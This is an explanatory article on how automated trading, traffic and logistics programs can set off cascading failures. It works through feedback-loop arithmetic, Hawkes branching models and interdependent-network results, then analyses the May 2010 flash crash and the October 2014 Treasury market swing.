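# Cascading failures among automated trading, traffic and logistics systems, and what circuit breakers can guarantee

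## What are these systems, and what counts as a cascading failure?

A cascading failure occurs when each failed or stressed part of a system makes further parts fail, so that the damage spreads beyond the original fault. In a power grid, the textbook example, one line trips and its current moves onto neighbouring lines, which overload and trip in turn. Markets, transport networks and supply chains can fail in the same way, and computer programs now make a large share of the routine decisions in all of them. Each program is designed to meet a narrow goal, such as a profitable quote, a short queue at a junction or low storage costs. They act on timescales ranging from millionths of a second to a week. Few of them are AI in the sense most people have had in mind since ChatGPT.

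### One decision from each family

Exchanges match buyers with sellers through an order book, a running list of all open offers to buy and to sell, ranked by price. Suppose the best offer to buy a share is £9.99 and the best offer to sell is £10.01. A market maker is a trader who continuously offers both to buy and to sell, and earns the two pence between those prices. Such offers supply liquidity, the ability to trade a given amount quickly without moving the price much. A pension fund selling 50,000 shares can get close to £9.99 for each only while there are enough offers to buy near that price. Once those run out, the fund can sell the rest only at lower prices.

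The market maker's program places and moves its two offers. To make a trading profit, it needs a good estimate of the price a moment from now, because an out-of-date offer loses money to whoever reacts first. In 2022 the AFM, the Dutch markets regulator, asked several high-frequency traders (firms whose programs place and cancel orders within milliseconds or less and hold positions briefly) what data their programs use. The AFM's *Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms* reports that they mainly use the order book: the quantities on offer, the recent price trend, volatility, and the imbalance between buying and selling interest over the last one, ten and twenty microseconds. If there are bids for 900 shares and offers to sell only 300, the price is more likely to rise than to fall, and the program moves both its offers up without using any information about the company's profits or prospects.

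The fastest automated traders react in millionths of a second. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) used exchange messages, including failed attempts to trade, to find races between fast traders for the same out-of-date offer. It counted about one race a minute in each share of the FTSE 100, the index of large British companies, and the races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second. *Latency & Performance*, an online textbook chapter, cites slides from March 2025 that put the fastest reaction on Deutsche Börse's trading system at 2.8 millionths of a second. A person takes roughly a quarter of a second to react, about 90,000 times as long.

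So people set limits around the program instead of supervising each quote. The Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), an industry-run body, describes these limits in *AI in Trading* (2026): price collars, which reject any order too far from the current price; caps on order size; and limits on the total position. They apply to each order after the program produces it and before it reaches the market. Staff can also switch the program off, and the exchange can halt trading.

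A traffic signal works about a million times more slowly. The decision is whether to end the main road's green light now or a few seconds later. In *Delivering the next generation of urban traffic management*, Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority, describes a system named SCOOT that detects traffic through sensors and adjusts signal timings to manage queues and give buses priority. Staff in a round-the-clock control centre can step in. UKAuthority's *Transport for London deploys new traffic signal system* reports that TfL moved almost 4,000 junctions and more than 16,000 traffic detectors onto a single cloud-based platform in two weeks.

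Route planners and air traffic managers make the same kind of choice on other scales. A navigation app picks the route with the shortest expected journey time, based on speeds reported by other phones, and the driver can ignore it. When more flights are heading for a stretch of European airspace than its controllers can handle, a program holds some of them on the ground. It assigns take-off slots in the order the flights would have reached that airspace, and controllers and airlines have minutes or hours to rearrange the slots.

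Logistics programs are slower still. A shop's ordering program may run once a day. It reads the stock on the shelf, the deliveries already on their way and past sales, and it weighs the cost of running short against the cost of leftovers. The standard formula for goods that do not keep sets the order quantity Q so that

P(demand ≤ Q) = c_short / (c_short + c_left),

where c_short is the cost of having one unit too few and c_left the cost of having one too many. If a missed sale costs £4 and a leftover £1, the shop should have enough on 80% of days. With demand averaging 100 units and varying by about 20 (a normal distribution with that standard deviation), Q comes to 117. A planner can overrule the number until the lorry is loaded. Crew rostering is a bigger problem of the same type: an airline's program searches a vast number of possible duty sequences for the cheapest set that covers every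 flight and respects the legal rest hours. It does this weeks ahead, then again in a hurry when a storm has left crews in the wrong cities, and at that point the airline's controllers often finish the job by hand.

### Rules, learned models and agents

Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on algorithmic trading* (2026) summarises the European legal definition of algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer algorithm automatically determines individual parameters of an order. The definition covers ten-line programs from the 1990s as well as programs that learn.

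The AFM's study illustrates the difference between hand-written and learned trading programs with a toy example: if the price one second from now will be higher, send a buy order. The forecast could come from a fixed rule written by experienced traders, for example that a share which has gained more than 1% in the past ten seconds will go on rising. Or the firm could fit a statistical model to past data, with a thousand inputs whose weights nobody chose by hand. The forecast is then learned, but a person still wrote the line that sends the order. Reinforcement learning replaces that line too. The program tries out actions, keeps those that made money, and ends up with a policy that its programmers could not have stated beforehand.

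A language-model agent uses a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, to choose its actions and carries them out with tools that let it, for example, run code, use the internet or place trades. The word "agent" alone does not always mean this kind of system. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) uses it in the older computer-science sense, which also includes heating controllers.

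Sources differ on how widely AI is used in trading as of 2026. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, surveyed 728 firms in the third quarter of 2025. Its *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026) counts 836 uses of AI, of which 10 were in algorithmic trading and 3 in high-frequency trading. Six days before presenting those numbers, ESMA (2026) had cited the "extended use of artificial intelligence in algorithmic trading" as a reason to brief national supervisors. AFM's *Proprietary traders make large-scale use of machine learning in trading algorithms*, a Dutch study of only four large firms, reports that 80 to 100% of the programs that traded shares and futures had a machine-learned component.

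These findings conflict less than they seem to. Only eight of ESMA's respondents were Dutch, a third of all respondents had ten staff or fewer, and a count of uses does not measure how much each one trades. Answers also depend on how the question is worded. The AFM noticed that a trading firm might deny using machine learning in its trading and then confirm that a learned model supplies its programs with a price. The AFM's figure is probably the better guide for specialists who make prices at high speed, though it is four years old and the AFM warns against applying it to all high-frequency trading.

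The sources agree that language-model agents are rarely used to trade directly. About 17% of the uses in ESMA's survey were agents of this type, mostly for internal work, and a tenth of those (some 14 systems) ran without a person in the loop. FMSB understands that nobody deploys generative AI in direct trading. In its example of a currency dealer, a language model turns news into a signal several steps before any order, because the model is too slow to be used closer to the order. The example also uses reinforcement learning to adjust client prices, subject to independent limits, whereas the AFM had found no reinforcement learning in 2022. In *AI in Capital Markets* (2026), the AFM judges that fully autonomous trading by AI agents "is not widespread". Breeden (2026) of the Bank of England said in *Agents of change* that trading firms mostly keep autonomous AI to lower-risk tasks such as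 research, but her evidence is the FMSB review, so she does not independently confirm its findings. She added that this could change quickly, and the Bank is still using simulations to study how such agents behave together.

Automated systems outside finance mostly use older methods. Slot allocation follows a queueing rule, and rosters come from mathematical optimisation, in which people specify the goal and constraints and a program searches for the best plan. Ordering programs commonly put a learned forecast of demand into a fixed formula, much as the market maker does with its price forecast. SCOOT had been running London's traffic lights for more than 30 years by 2024, when TfL announced a platform for its possible successor, FUSION. Under plans for 2026, TfL would give FUSION more data and computing power, which is very different from having a chatbot control the lights. Past failures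 shouldn't be assumed to involve AI either, since the selling program at the centre of the American market crash of May 2010 followed a fixed rule.

### Three routes to a wide failure

When one part of a system fails, its load can shift onto its neighbours, and whether they fail too depends on their spare capacity. If four power lines, or four airports, each run at 80% of capacity and one fails, the other three split its load, rise to about 107%, and fail as well. If they each run at 70%, the same initial failure raises the other three to only about 93%, and they keep working. In general, n equal parts that share a load evenly can survive the loss of one only if each normally runs at no more than (n − 1)/n of its capacity, which is 75% for four.

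Feedback between automated systems can cause a cascading failure even when no part is broken. One program sells and the price dips, which triggers a second program to sell too. Market makers withdraw their offers to protect themselves, so each further sale moves the price more than the last. FMSB describes a version involving a single self-learning program, which treats the price movement it has caused as new information and trades faster in response. Darius and colleagues call a system's behaviour emergent when it arises from the interaction of the parts and nobody can deduce it from the parts alone. This makes safety testing difficult, because every program can pass its own tests and the system as a whole can still fail.

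In a common-cause failure, several parts fail at once from one shared cause, without passing the failure to each other. From outside, this looks much like a cascade. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers in many industries within hours. The machines did not infect one another, so cutting the links between them would have saved none. It helps to stagger updates, use different suppliers and check shared inputs before everything depends on them. Finance has many shared suppliers, and in ESMA's survey 47% of firms named Microsoft as their main outside provider of AI services.

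The routes can be hard to tell apart afterwards. In April 2025 a false post on X, from an account with just over 1,100 followers, claimed that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause in tariffs. Within minutes the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, swung from a loss of 4.7% to a gain of 3.4%, then fell back after the White House denied the story. AFM presents this as a feedback loop among trading programs. It may have been one, but programs and people reacting independently to the same headline would also have bought at the same moment, and an index chart does not show which explanation is right. The difference matters because a pause in trading interrupts a loop, whereas a shared false input calls for better checking of sources. Real events also often combine routes. For example, one bad update can disable three depots, and their orders can then overload a fourth.

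### Tight coupling and the loss of slack

The sociologist Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984) gives the classic account of why some systems absorb a fault and others let it spread. Perrow called a system tightly coupled when its processes cannot be delayed, its steps must follow a fixed order, there is only one way to reach the goal, and the only buffers are those designed in beforehand. A chemical plant is tightly coupled, while a university is loosely coupled because a cancelled lecture can move to next week. Perrow argued that serious accidents will eventually happen in tightly coupled systems whose interactions are too complex to foresee, however careful the staff. Scholars of air traffic control and aircraft carriers have disputed that such accidents are inevitable, pointing to long safe records in work that fits his description. Even if they are right, a fault in a tightly coupled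 system gives people little time and few alternatives.

Slack is whatever absorbs a disturbance, such as spare capacity, stock, time or money. Optimisation tends to remove it, as the shop's formula shows. The program orders 117 units against an average demand of 100, a buffer of 17, because a missing unit costs the shop £4. Suppose the product is a machine part, and each missing part also costs the customer's factory £20 in lost output. Counting that loss would raise the right service level from 80% to 96% and the buffer from 17 units to 35. But the loss falls on the customer, so the program's calculation leaves it out. The resulting order is correct by the program's own measure, but the buffer is only about half what would be best for the shop and customer together. Optimisation also tends to remove slack needed for rare disruptions that don't appear in the past data, and to cut idle aircraft,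 reserve crews and time between connections, whose cost is visible every day but which help on only a few days a year.

In markets, the slack is the waiting offers in the order book, and automation's effect on it is less clear. AFM argues that better price forecasts lower a market maker's risk of trading against someone better informed, so it can quote a narrower gap between its buying and selling prices and may stay in a volatile market that human traders would have left. The same report warns that programs that respond alike to signs of distress can drain liquidity all at once. Automation may therefore add slack on ordinary days but reduce it on the worst ones.

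Designers can add more slack or try to interrupt a failure by other means. A circuit breaker is a rule that automatically pauses or slows activity when a measured quantity, such as a price drop, crosses a threshold, and later lets the activity resume. Redundancy means duplicate parts or capacity that can take over when the first fails. A separate shutdown path can stop a system without sharing any hardware, software or data with it.

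## Why can systems that are stable alone become unstable together?

Suppose two trading programs link two exchanges. Program A watches a share's price on the first exchange and trades the share on the second, while program B does the reverse. If the price on the first exchange falls by 1%, A sells until the price on the second has fallen by 0.9%, and B then passes nine-tenths of that fall back to the first. Each program has a gain of 0.9. The loop gain is the size of a disturbance after one trip round the loop divided by its size before, which here is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The original 1% fall comes back as a further fall of 0.81%, then 0.66%, and after ten rounds only 0.12%. The disturbance dies out, but the falls on the first exchange add up to about 5.3%, so even a stable loop can magnify a shock several times.

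If A trades more aggressively, with a gain of 1.2, the loop gain becomes 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08. Each fall is then 8% larger than the last, and the disturbance doubles in about nine rounds. Neither program is faulty. If A's developers test it against recorded prices, which cannot respond to its trades, it makes a sale of predictable size and stops. The instability appears only when B's trades change the price that A responds to.

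How much time people have to intervene depends on how long each round takes. If a round takes an hour, as it might between two ordering programs in a supply chain, staff have nine hours before the disturbance doubles and almost four days before it grows a thousandfold. If a round takes a millisecond, the disturbance doubles in nine milliseconds and grows a thousandfold in 90. The fast loop completes 250 rounds in the quarter of a second a person needs to react, which in theory would multiply the disturbance by more than 200 million. In practice, something else would stop it first, such as a position limit or an order book with no bids left.

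The small-gain theorem in control theory generalizes this arithmetic. A system's gain is the largest factor by which it can enlarge any input. If two systems are each stable on their own and the product of their gains is below 1, the loop they form is also stable. *On the input-output stability of time-varying nonlinear feedback systems Part one* (Zames, 1966) derives stability conditions without assuming that a system responds in proportion to its input, or in the same way at all times. This generality is useful because trading programs often do neither.

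A loop can be stable even when the product of the largest gains is above 1, so the theorem can be used to prove that a loop is stable but not that it is unstable. Suppose A multiplies slow price movements by 1.2 and fast ones by 0.5, while B multiplies slow ones by 0.3 and fast ones by 0.9. The largest gains, 1.2 and 0.9, multiply to 1.08. But the gain around the loop is 0.36 for slow movements and 0.45 for fast ones, so both die out.

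Checking programs two at a time is not enough either. If each program in a group passes on 0.4 of any disturbance to every other program, any two form a loop with a gain of only 0.16. With three programs, each receives 0.4 from two others, so a disturbance they all share shrinks to 0.8 of its size each round. With four, each receives 0.4 from three others, and the disturbance grows by 20% a round. *An ISS Small-Gain Theorem for General Networks* (Dashkovskiy, Rüffer and Wirth, 2005) extended the theorem to any number of systems. When responses are proportional, its condition is that the spectral radius of the table of gains stays below 1. For gains like these, the spectral radius is the factor by which the fastest-growing pattern of disturbance grows each round, which is 1.2 for the four programs.

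### Events that trigger more events

Some disturbances, such as trades, cancelled orders or failed components, are easier to count than to measure. The Hawkes process, a statistical model that researchers also use for earthquakes and their aftershocks, describes events that arrive from outside at a base rate, with each event temporarily raising the chance of more. The branching ratio η, which plays the same role as loop gain, is the average number of further events that one event directly triggers.

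Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, apply the model to populations of AI agents in which a harmful action by one makes harmful actions by others more likely. Both work in the US Federal Reserve System but write in their own names, and they label the text, dated August 2026, as preliminary. In their uniform population of K agents, each event triggers an average of η/K events at every agent, which makes η in total. Those events trigger η² more, then η³, and so on. If η is below 1, the series has a finite sum:

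mean event rate = base rate × (1 + η + η² + …) = base rate / (1 − η).

If outside causes produce one event an hour, a ratio η of 0.8 gives five events an hour in total and a ratio of 0.95 gives 20, so strengthening the reactions by less than a fifth quadruples the rate. The mean rate grows without limit as η approaches 1. *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model* (2013) explains that, below 1, η is also the share of all events that earlier events triggered. At 0.95, only one event in 20 has an outside cause.

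Cascades vary widely in size. In the standard version of the model, the number of events that each event triggers follows a Poisson distribution. At η = 0.95, 39% of outside events trigger nothing, while the average cascade has 20 events, including the first, with a standard deviation of 87. Staff could watch a system close to its threshold for a long time and see mostly trivial incidents.

Nagaraj and Lee's simulations agree with the formula to within 1%, excluding η = 0.95, where the simulated rates varied too much to be useful. This agreement checks the algebra but is not evidence about any real market, because all their parameter values are illustrative.

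Other researchers have tried to measure the ratio in markets by counting price changes as events. In *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, Filimonov and Sornette (2012) fitted the model to S&P 500 futures from 1998 to 2010, using windows of 10 to 30 minutes. Their estimate rose over the period and settled between 0.7 and 0.8 after early 2007, and they linked the rise to the spread of algorithmic trading. *Critical reflexivity in financial markets* (2013) challenged the claim of a long-term rise. According to the review *Hawkes processes in finance* (2015), Hardiman and Bouchaud then used a simpler estimator and again found that the ratio was stable over ten years and close to 1. But the 2013 study of calibration warned of "apparent criticality", in which fitting problems make a market look closer to the threshold than it is.

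The disagreement is large in practice, because each outside event leads to five events in total at a ratio of 0.8 and to 100 at 0.99. A high estimate doesn't necessarily mean strong feedback, since many traders reacting separately to the same burst of news also produce clusters of events. Nagaraj and Lee accept that total event counts cannot separate the two explanations without strong assumptions. The market studies are also all more than ten years old, so they can't establish how strongly today's programs react to each other.

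### Dividing a population into groups

The Hawkes model also suggests a remedy, which is to divide the population into m equal groups that cannot affect each other. Each agent then reacts to only K/m agents, still with strength η/K for each, so the branching ratio within a group is η/m. Nagaraj and Lee use the example of a population with a ratio of 1.5, in which events multiply without end. If this population is split in two, each half has a ratio of 0.75 and its event rate settles at four times the base rate. The same split cuts the event rate of an already stable population with a ratio of 0.95 from 20 times the base rate to 1.9 times.

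This result assumes that agents react no more strongly to the neighbours they have left. A program that used to watch 20 exchanges and now watches ten may simply give each of them twice the weight, and then the ratio stays at 1.5. An earlier chapter of the same text in effect covers this less favourable case. It uses a random network in which failures pass along links with some probability, and each group keeps the full branching ratio after the split. With a ratio of 1.5, the share S of the population that a large cascade reaches is the solution of

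S = 1 − e^(−1.5S),

which is about 58%. After a split into three groups, a cascade that starts in one of them can reach only 19% of the whole population. Every group is still unstable, but the damage stops at its edge.

Nagaraj and Lee point out that even that limit applies to each starting point separately. An attacker who starts cascades in all three groups at once restores the full 58%. A common-cause failure, such as a faulty software update that reaches every group, could do the same.

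### Networks that depend on each other

The links described so far carry reactions, but a link can also be a dependency. For example, a power station needs a control computer, and the computer needs electricity. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009; published in *Nature* in 2010) studies pairs of networks that depend on each other in this way. Each node has one partner in the other network and stops working when its partner does. To keep working, it must also belong to the main connected cluster of its own network, so a station that loses its connection to the grid counts as failed even if it is undamaged.

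The calculation starts by removing a random fraction of nodes from one network, along with their partners in the other. Some of the remaining nodes are cut off from their network's main cluster and fail. Their partners in the other network then fail too, which cuts off more nodes there, and the failures pass back and forth until no more nodes fail.

An isolated large random network whose nodes have k links on average keeps a main cluster as long as more than 1/k of its nodes survive the initial damage. A pair of such networks that depend on each other needs more than 2.4554/k to survive. With an average of four links, the isolated network can lose almost 75% of its nodes at random before the main cluster disappears, while the pair can lose only 38.6%.

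Dependent networks also fail more suddenly. As damage increases, the main cluster of an isolated network shrinks gradually to nothing, while dependent networks collapse abruptly. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) describes this contrast as a general result. When the equations of Buldyrev and colleagues are solved for an average of four links per node, initial damage that removes 38% of the nodes leaves about 37% of each network working at the end, while damage that removes 40% leaves none.

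An operator watching that collapse could easily think the worst was over midway through. After the initial loss of 40%, the working share falls to 53%, 43% and 39% in the first three stages. The losses then shrink to about one and a half percentage points a stage around the eighth, but they grow again after that, and by the fifteenth stage no main cluster is left.

Hubs, the nodes with very many links, make an isolated network more robust to random failures. When two networks depend on each other, however, a hub in one may depend on a node in the other that has only one or two links, and the hub fails as soon as that node loses contact with the rest of its own network. For the same average number of links, interdependent networks with a few large hubs and many poorly connected nodes therefore collapse sooner than those with more evenly spread links.

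The assumption that every node fails without its partner is a strong one, since many real control rooms have batteries and some power stations can run under manual control. *Modeling and Analysis of Cascading Failures in Interdependent Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018) cites a follow-up by Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin, which found that weakening the dependence between the networks turns the abrupt collapse into a gradual one. Enough backups can therefore make a failure gradual as well as delay it, and give people a warning while part of the system still works.

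Links between networks can also suppress cascades. *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht, 2011) models networks that share load, as power grids do. Each node can hold a limited amount of load. When it exceeds that limit, it passes one unit to each neighbour, which may then exceed its own limit and do the same. The simulations used two networks of 2,000 nodes. Each node had three links inside its own network and, with probability p, one link to the other network.

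The chance of a cascade overloading more than half of one network fell by about 70% as the share of nodes linked to the other network rose from almost zero to 7.5%. Most cascades are small, so the neighbouring network can usually absorb the load that spills into it. Above 7.5%, large cascades became more frequent again. The extra links let more cascades spread in from the neighbouring network, and they added capacity, which in this model fills up with load and leads to larger cascades.

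The value of p that is best for one network is not best for the two combined. The largest cascades across the combined system grew with every increase in p, even in the range where each network was becoming safer. To find out why, Brummitt and colleagues ran a version that redirected links within each network to the other network instead of adding new ones. The largest combined cascades then grew very little, which suggests that the extra load was the main cause.

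These findings are compatible with those of Buldyrev and colleagues because the links do different things. If one airport can divert flights to another, the link spreads load, and a few such links help both airports. If the second airport's check-in system runs on the first airport's computers, the link is a dependency and spreads no load. Real connections often combine the two, so the number of links alone is a poor measure of risk.

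### What happens when participants adapt

All these models fix the rules of reaction and assume that the pattern of links is known. Real traders and operators rewrite their programs, switch them off, find new suppliers and make repairs, so the exact thresholds are unlikely to hold in practice. Brummitt and colleagues note that their model does not follow the physical laws of electric current, so 7.5% is not a suitable target for grid owners. Nagaraj and Lee expect a threshold to exist across many kinds of network, with a value that varies between them.

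The prediction of endless growth doesn't hold for real markets either, because events in the Hawkes model can only trigger more events. In a real market, a falling price also attracts buyers, and sellers eventually reach their limits. *Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process* (2014), the source of the simpler estimator, acknowledges that real markets plausibly have non-linear behaviour that the model leaves out. A more realistic model would have a branching ratio that changes over time, usually staying below 1 but sometimes briefly rising above it.

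An average ratio below 1 can miss a dangerous burst if it is taken over a quiet period or over a window much longer than the burst. For example, if the ratio is 0.8 for nine and a half minutes and 1.2 for half a minute, the average over the ten minutes is 0.82. But if a round takes one second, the disturbance can grow about 240-fold during that half-minute.

Agents are likely to react more strongly to one another under stress. Nagaraj and Lee analyse a model in which each agent adds to its own behaviour a fraction λ of the average behaviour of the others, which multiplies the group average by 1/(1 − λ). If λ is 0.2 in calm conditions and 0.8 under stress, the multiplier rises from 1.25 to 5, so the average harm quadruples even if no agent receives a larger shock of its own and every agent runs a different model. Dividing the agents into groups reduces this risk only if the groups come under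 stress at different times, and in a market-wide panic λ would rise in all of them at once.

The small-gain theorem is the best suited to programs that adapt, because it requires only an upper limit on how strongly each one reacts. A firm can rewrite its strategy every night, and the loop stays stable as long as the product of the gains stays below 1. Such a limit is hard to enforce. A cap on the size of each order does not cap a program's gain if the program can respond to a larger price fall by sending more orders. The safe level for one firm also depends on how strongly the others react, which it cannot see. Nagaraj and Lee call the table of who triggers whom the hardest part of their model to estimate. Someone would therefore have to collect information across firms before anyone could rely on the theorem's guarantee.

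The case for testing systems together also holds, because it does not depend on any particular threshold. Adaptation may even strengthen it, since a program that passed a joint test last month may be interacting with different programs today.

Brummitt and colleagues account for one kind of adaptation by asking how many links to the other network each owner would choose. When one network's nodes had three internal links and the other's had four, the best p was about 0.05 for the lower-capacity network and about 0.3 for the higher-capacity one, so at most one owner could have its preferred level. Cascades from the higher-capacity network to the lower were also about 25% larger on average than those going the other way. This gives each owner a reason to build more capacity than its neighbour, and the researchers suggest that an arms race could follow. In their model, the load that fills the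 new capacity would then cause larger cascades across the whole system.

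## How have trading algorithms turned a local shock into a market crash?

On 6 May 2010 the price of American share-index futures fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes. The official account of this "flash crash" is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the US futures and share regulators, the CFTC and SEC. It describes a feedback loop much like those in the previous section, except that these programs were trading real money.

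The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500. A futures contract commits two parties to trade later at a price fixed now. Investors who fear a fall often sell E-minis because this is quicker than selling shares in 500 companies. Each contract was worth about $55,000 at the time.

### 6 May 2010, up to the pause

Worries about Greek government debt had been pushing prices down all day. By 2:30 p.m. in New York, before the crash began, market depth (the quantity of standing orders) on the buying side for E-minis had fallen to $2.65 billion, from almost $6 billion in the early morning.

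At 2:32 an asset manager started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth $4.1 billion, as protection against a fall in the shares it owned. The CFTC and SEC did not name the firm, but Mother Jones (2010) identified it as Waddell & Reed Financial of Kansas. The program aimed to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time. The firm had made a sale of at least this size within the previous year, partly by hand and partly with programs that took account of price, time and volume. The first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell in that earlier sale, compared with about 20 minutes in this one.

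High-frequency traders were among the first buyers. They accumulated about 3,300 contracts, 4% of what the firm wanted to sell, and resold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44. This was normal for traders who hold positions briefly, but it added to the volume, and the sale program responded to higher volume by selling faster.

A simple model shows how strong this loop could be. Suppose other traders exchange B contracts a minute whatever the program does, and each contract it sells changes hands m times within the minute, including the first sale. The volume V in minute t is then

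V(t) = B + 0.09 × m × V(t − 1),

so the loop gain is 0.09m. If each contract changes hands only once, volume settles at 1.1 times B. If it changes hands five times, the gain is 0.45 and volume settles at 1.8 times B, so the program sells about 65% faster although no new investor has arrived. At 12 times, the gain is 1.08 and the selling accelerates until the program runs out of contracts. These values of m are illustrative, but they show why volume was a poor guide to how much the market could absorb.

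The fall spread to shares through arbitrage, which means buying something where it is cheap and selling it, or a close substitute, where it is more expensive. E-minis had become cheap compared with the shares in the index, so arbitrageurs bought the futures and sold either those shares or SPY, a large fund that holds them. These trades absorbed some of the selling in futures but put downward pressure on share prices. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, both the futures and SPY fell by about 3% between 2:41 and 2:44.

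By 2:45 few traders wanted to hold E-minis for more than a moment. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts, about half the total volume, yet their combined holdings rose by only about 200. The regulators called this a "hot potato" effect. Standing buy orders had fallen to $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level. That was enough to buy roughly 1,100 contracts, while the sale program still had about 40,000 to sell. At 2:45:28 the exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds.

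Market makers in shares were withdrawing at about the same time. Many of their systems stopped automatically when prices moved beyond preset limits, and staff then had to decide whether it was safe to restart. Some firms came back with wider gaps between their buying and selling prices, some offered smaller quantities, and others left altogether. Testimony to the U.S. Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee quotes the regulators' finding that firms named data integrity as their "number one concern" and had automated stops for questionable data. According to the testimony, heavy trading delayed the data feeds, which triggered those stops. If so, there was a second loop in which more trading led to later data, fewer market makers and larger price movements, which set off more trading.

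### The dispute over causes

The exchange's operator objected to the regulators' emphasis on the sale program. It said the order was a legitimate hedge and made up 1.3% of the day's 5.7 million contracts and less than 9% of the volume traded while it was running. More than half of the order went through after the pause, when prices were recovering.

But the program's share of volume understates its importance, because contracts that fast traders pass back and forth count towards volume every time. The number of contracts that needed a lasting buyer matters more. Between 2:32 and 2:45, investors who were reducing their positions for longer than a few minutes sold a net total of over 80,000 contracts, while investors building positions bought about 50,000. The program accounted for about 35,000 of those sales. Without it, purchases would have slightly exceeded sales if everyone else had behaved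 the same way. They would not have, since some of the buyers came only because prices had fallen, but the calculation still makes it hard to argue that the program played no part in the crash.

*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) tracked individual accounts using the exchange's record of every E-mini transaction on 6 May and the three days before. It concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by demanding immediacy, which means accepting the best available price at once instead of posting an order and waiting. When only a few contracts remained at a given price, the fastest programs took them first. The price then moved, and slower traders had to accept a worse one.

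Kirilenko and colleagues report in the later journal version that the most active of these traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. The same behaviour had not caused comparable damage on the three earlier days, so a test of one of these programs under normal conditions would probably have revealed no problem. The comparison covers only three earlier days and only futures, and records of completed trades don't include cancelled orders.

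Another paper called *The Flash Crash* (Menkveld and Yueshen, 2019) gives arbitrage a different role. Menkveld and Yueshen compared prices on different trading venues at short intervals and found signs that arbitrage had broken down. They explain in INSEAD Knowledge that prices for the same stocks stopped matching across venues just before the crash, and that the stocks where this happened first were also the first to crash. A large seller normally reaches buyers in several markets because arbitrageurs buy in one and sell in another. If they stop, the seller has only the buyers in its own market.

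This seems to contradict the regulators' account, in which arbitrage carried the fall into shares, but both accounts can be right about different minutes of the crash. While arbitrage works, it spreads a sale over many markets, so each falls a little. Once it stops, the market where the seller is trading falls much further. Brummitt and colleagues found a similar trade-off in load-sharing networks. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence "suggestive". Market stress could have both disrupted arbitrage and pushed down prices, in which case the stocks under most stress would have had the most disrupted arbitrage and the largest price falls.

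Almost five years after the crash, US prosecutors named another suspected contributor, Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London. They charged him with spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel. Large sell orders that will never trade can still push the price down, because other programs use the imbalance between buy and sell orders to predict prices. According to the authorities, Sarao's program kept $170 million to $200 million of such orders in the E-mini market on 6 May, at times more than a fifth of all sell orders, and he switched it off at about 2:40. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to spoofing and wire fraud, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home confinement.

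The plea established that he manipulated the market, but not that he caused the crash. He had used similar methods on many other days when no crash followed. His orders also disappeared shortly before the steepest fall, so he more plausibly contributed to the market's earlier weakness than triggered the crash. Because the case relied on records of cancelled orders, it did show what the earlier research could have missed.

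The sale program is the best-supported trigger, but its pace and the thin market mattered more than its size, since the same firm had sold as much before without a crash. The fast traders' reactions then made the fall steeper. None of the studies can establish how far prices would have fallen without one of these elements.

### The Treasury market, 15 October 2014

The market for US government bonds, or Treasuries, is one of the world's most liquid, and it had a similar swing on 15 October 2014, except that prices rose first and then fell. Between 9:33 and 9:39 a.m. the yield on the ten-year bond fell from 2.02% to 1.86%, a price rise of roughly 1.4%. By 9:45 the yield was back at 1.99%. No news explained either movement.

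Five US agencies examined the episode in the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Joint Staff Report* (2015), using trades and orders from the main electronic markets, identified by participant, for that day and 16 others. Weak retail sales figures had come out at 8:30. Based on the previous two years, a surprise of that size should have lowered the yield by about 0.02 percentage points, but it fell by 0.11 within 25 minutes. Many investors were closing bets on higher interest rates, which may explain the strong reaction, but their positions changed little during the 12 minutes starting at 9:33.

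The staff looked for a large or mistaken order that could explain the event and found none. Two purchases in the futures market near the start were for $300 million and $210 million, but purchases of that size regularly occur without such effects. But the market was already thin. Depth had dropped sharply in the hour after the retail figures, and between 9:30 and 9:45 it was about a fifth of its average for the year, while trading volume was six to ten times its normal level.

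The two main groups of traders reduced their risk in different ways. Principal trading firms, which trade their own money almost entirely by program, kept their buying and selling prices close together but offered to trade much smaller quantities. Bank dealers widened the gap between their prices, and for short periods offered almost no bonds for sale in part of the market.

Market makers offer worse terms or leave when prices become volatile, because each bad trade loses them more. Suppose a market maker gains one cent when a trade goes well and loses five when the price moves before its program can update the offer. It breaks even if one trade in six goes badly. If volatility raises the loss to 20 cents, it breaks even only if one trade in 21 does. It can widen its prices to earn more per trade, shrink its offers to limit the damage, or leave. Each choice makes sense for the firm but leaves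 less depth for everyone else, so the next order moves the price further and raises the other firms' risk.

Because the most active programs shrank their offers, the usual warning sign, the gap between the best buying and selling prices, barely moved. In the futures market, it averaged 1.2 ticks that day (a tick is the smallest price step), compared with about 1.05 on calm days. But during the 12 minutes, a trader who wanted to buy $100 million of ten-year bonds, a large but not unusual amount, would have had to accept prices far from the best one on display.

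The price rose partly because other programs were buying aggressively. The staff checked, program by program, whether each purchase reduced or increased the risk the program already carried. Most of the aggressive buying by principal trading firms increased it, so most of it was not the routine buying that market makers do to balance their positions after selling a lot of bonds. One set of programs was following the price upwards while another kept making markets, and the second set probably helped to prevent gaps between one trade and the next. The firms' net position as a group hardly changed, so group totals would have hidden this split.

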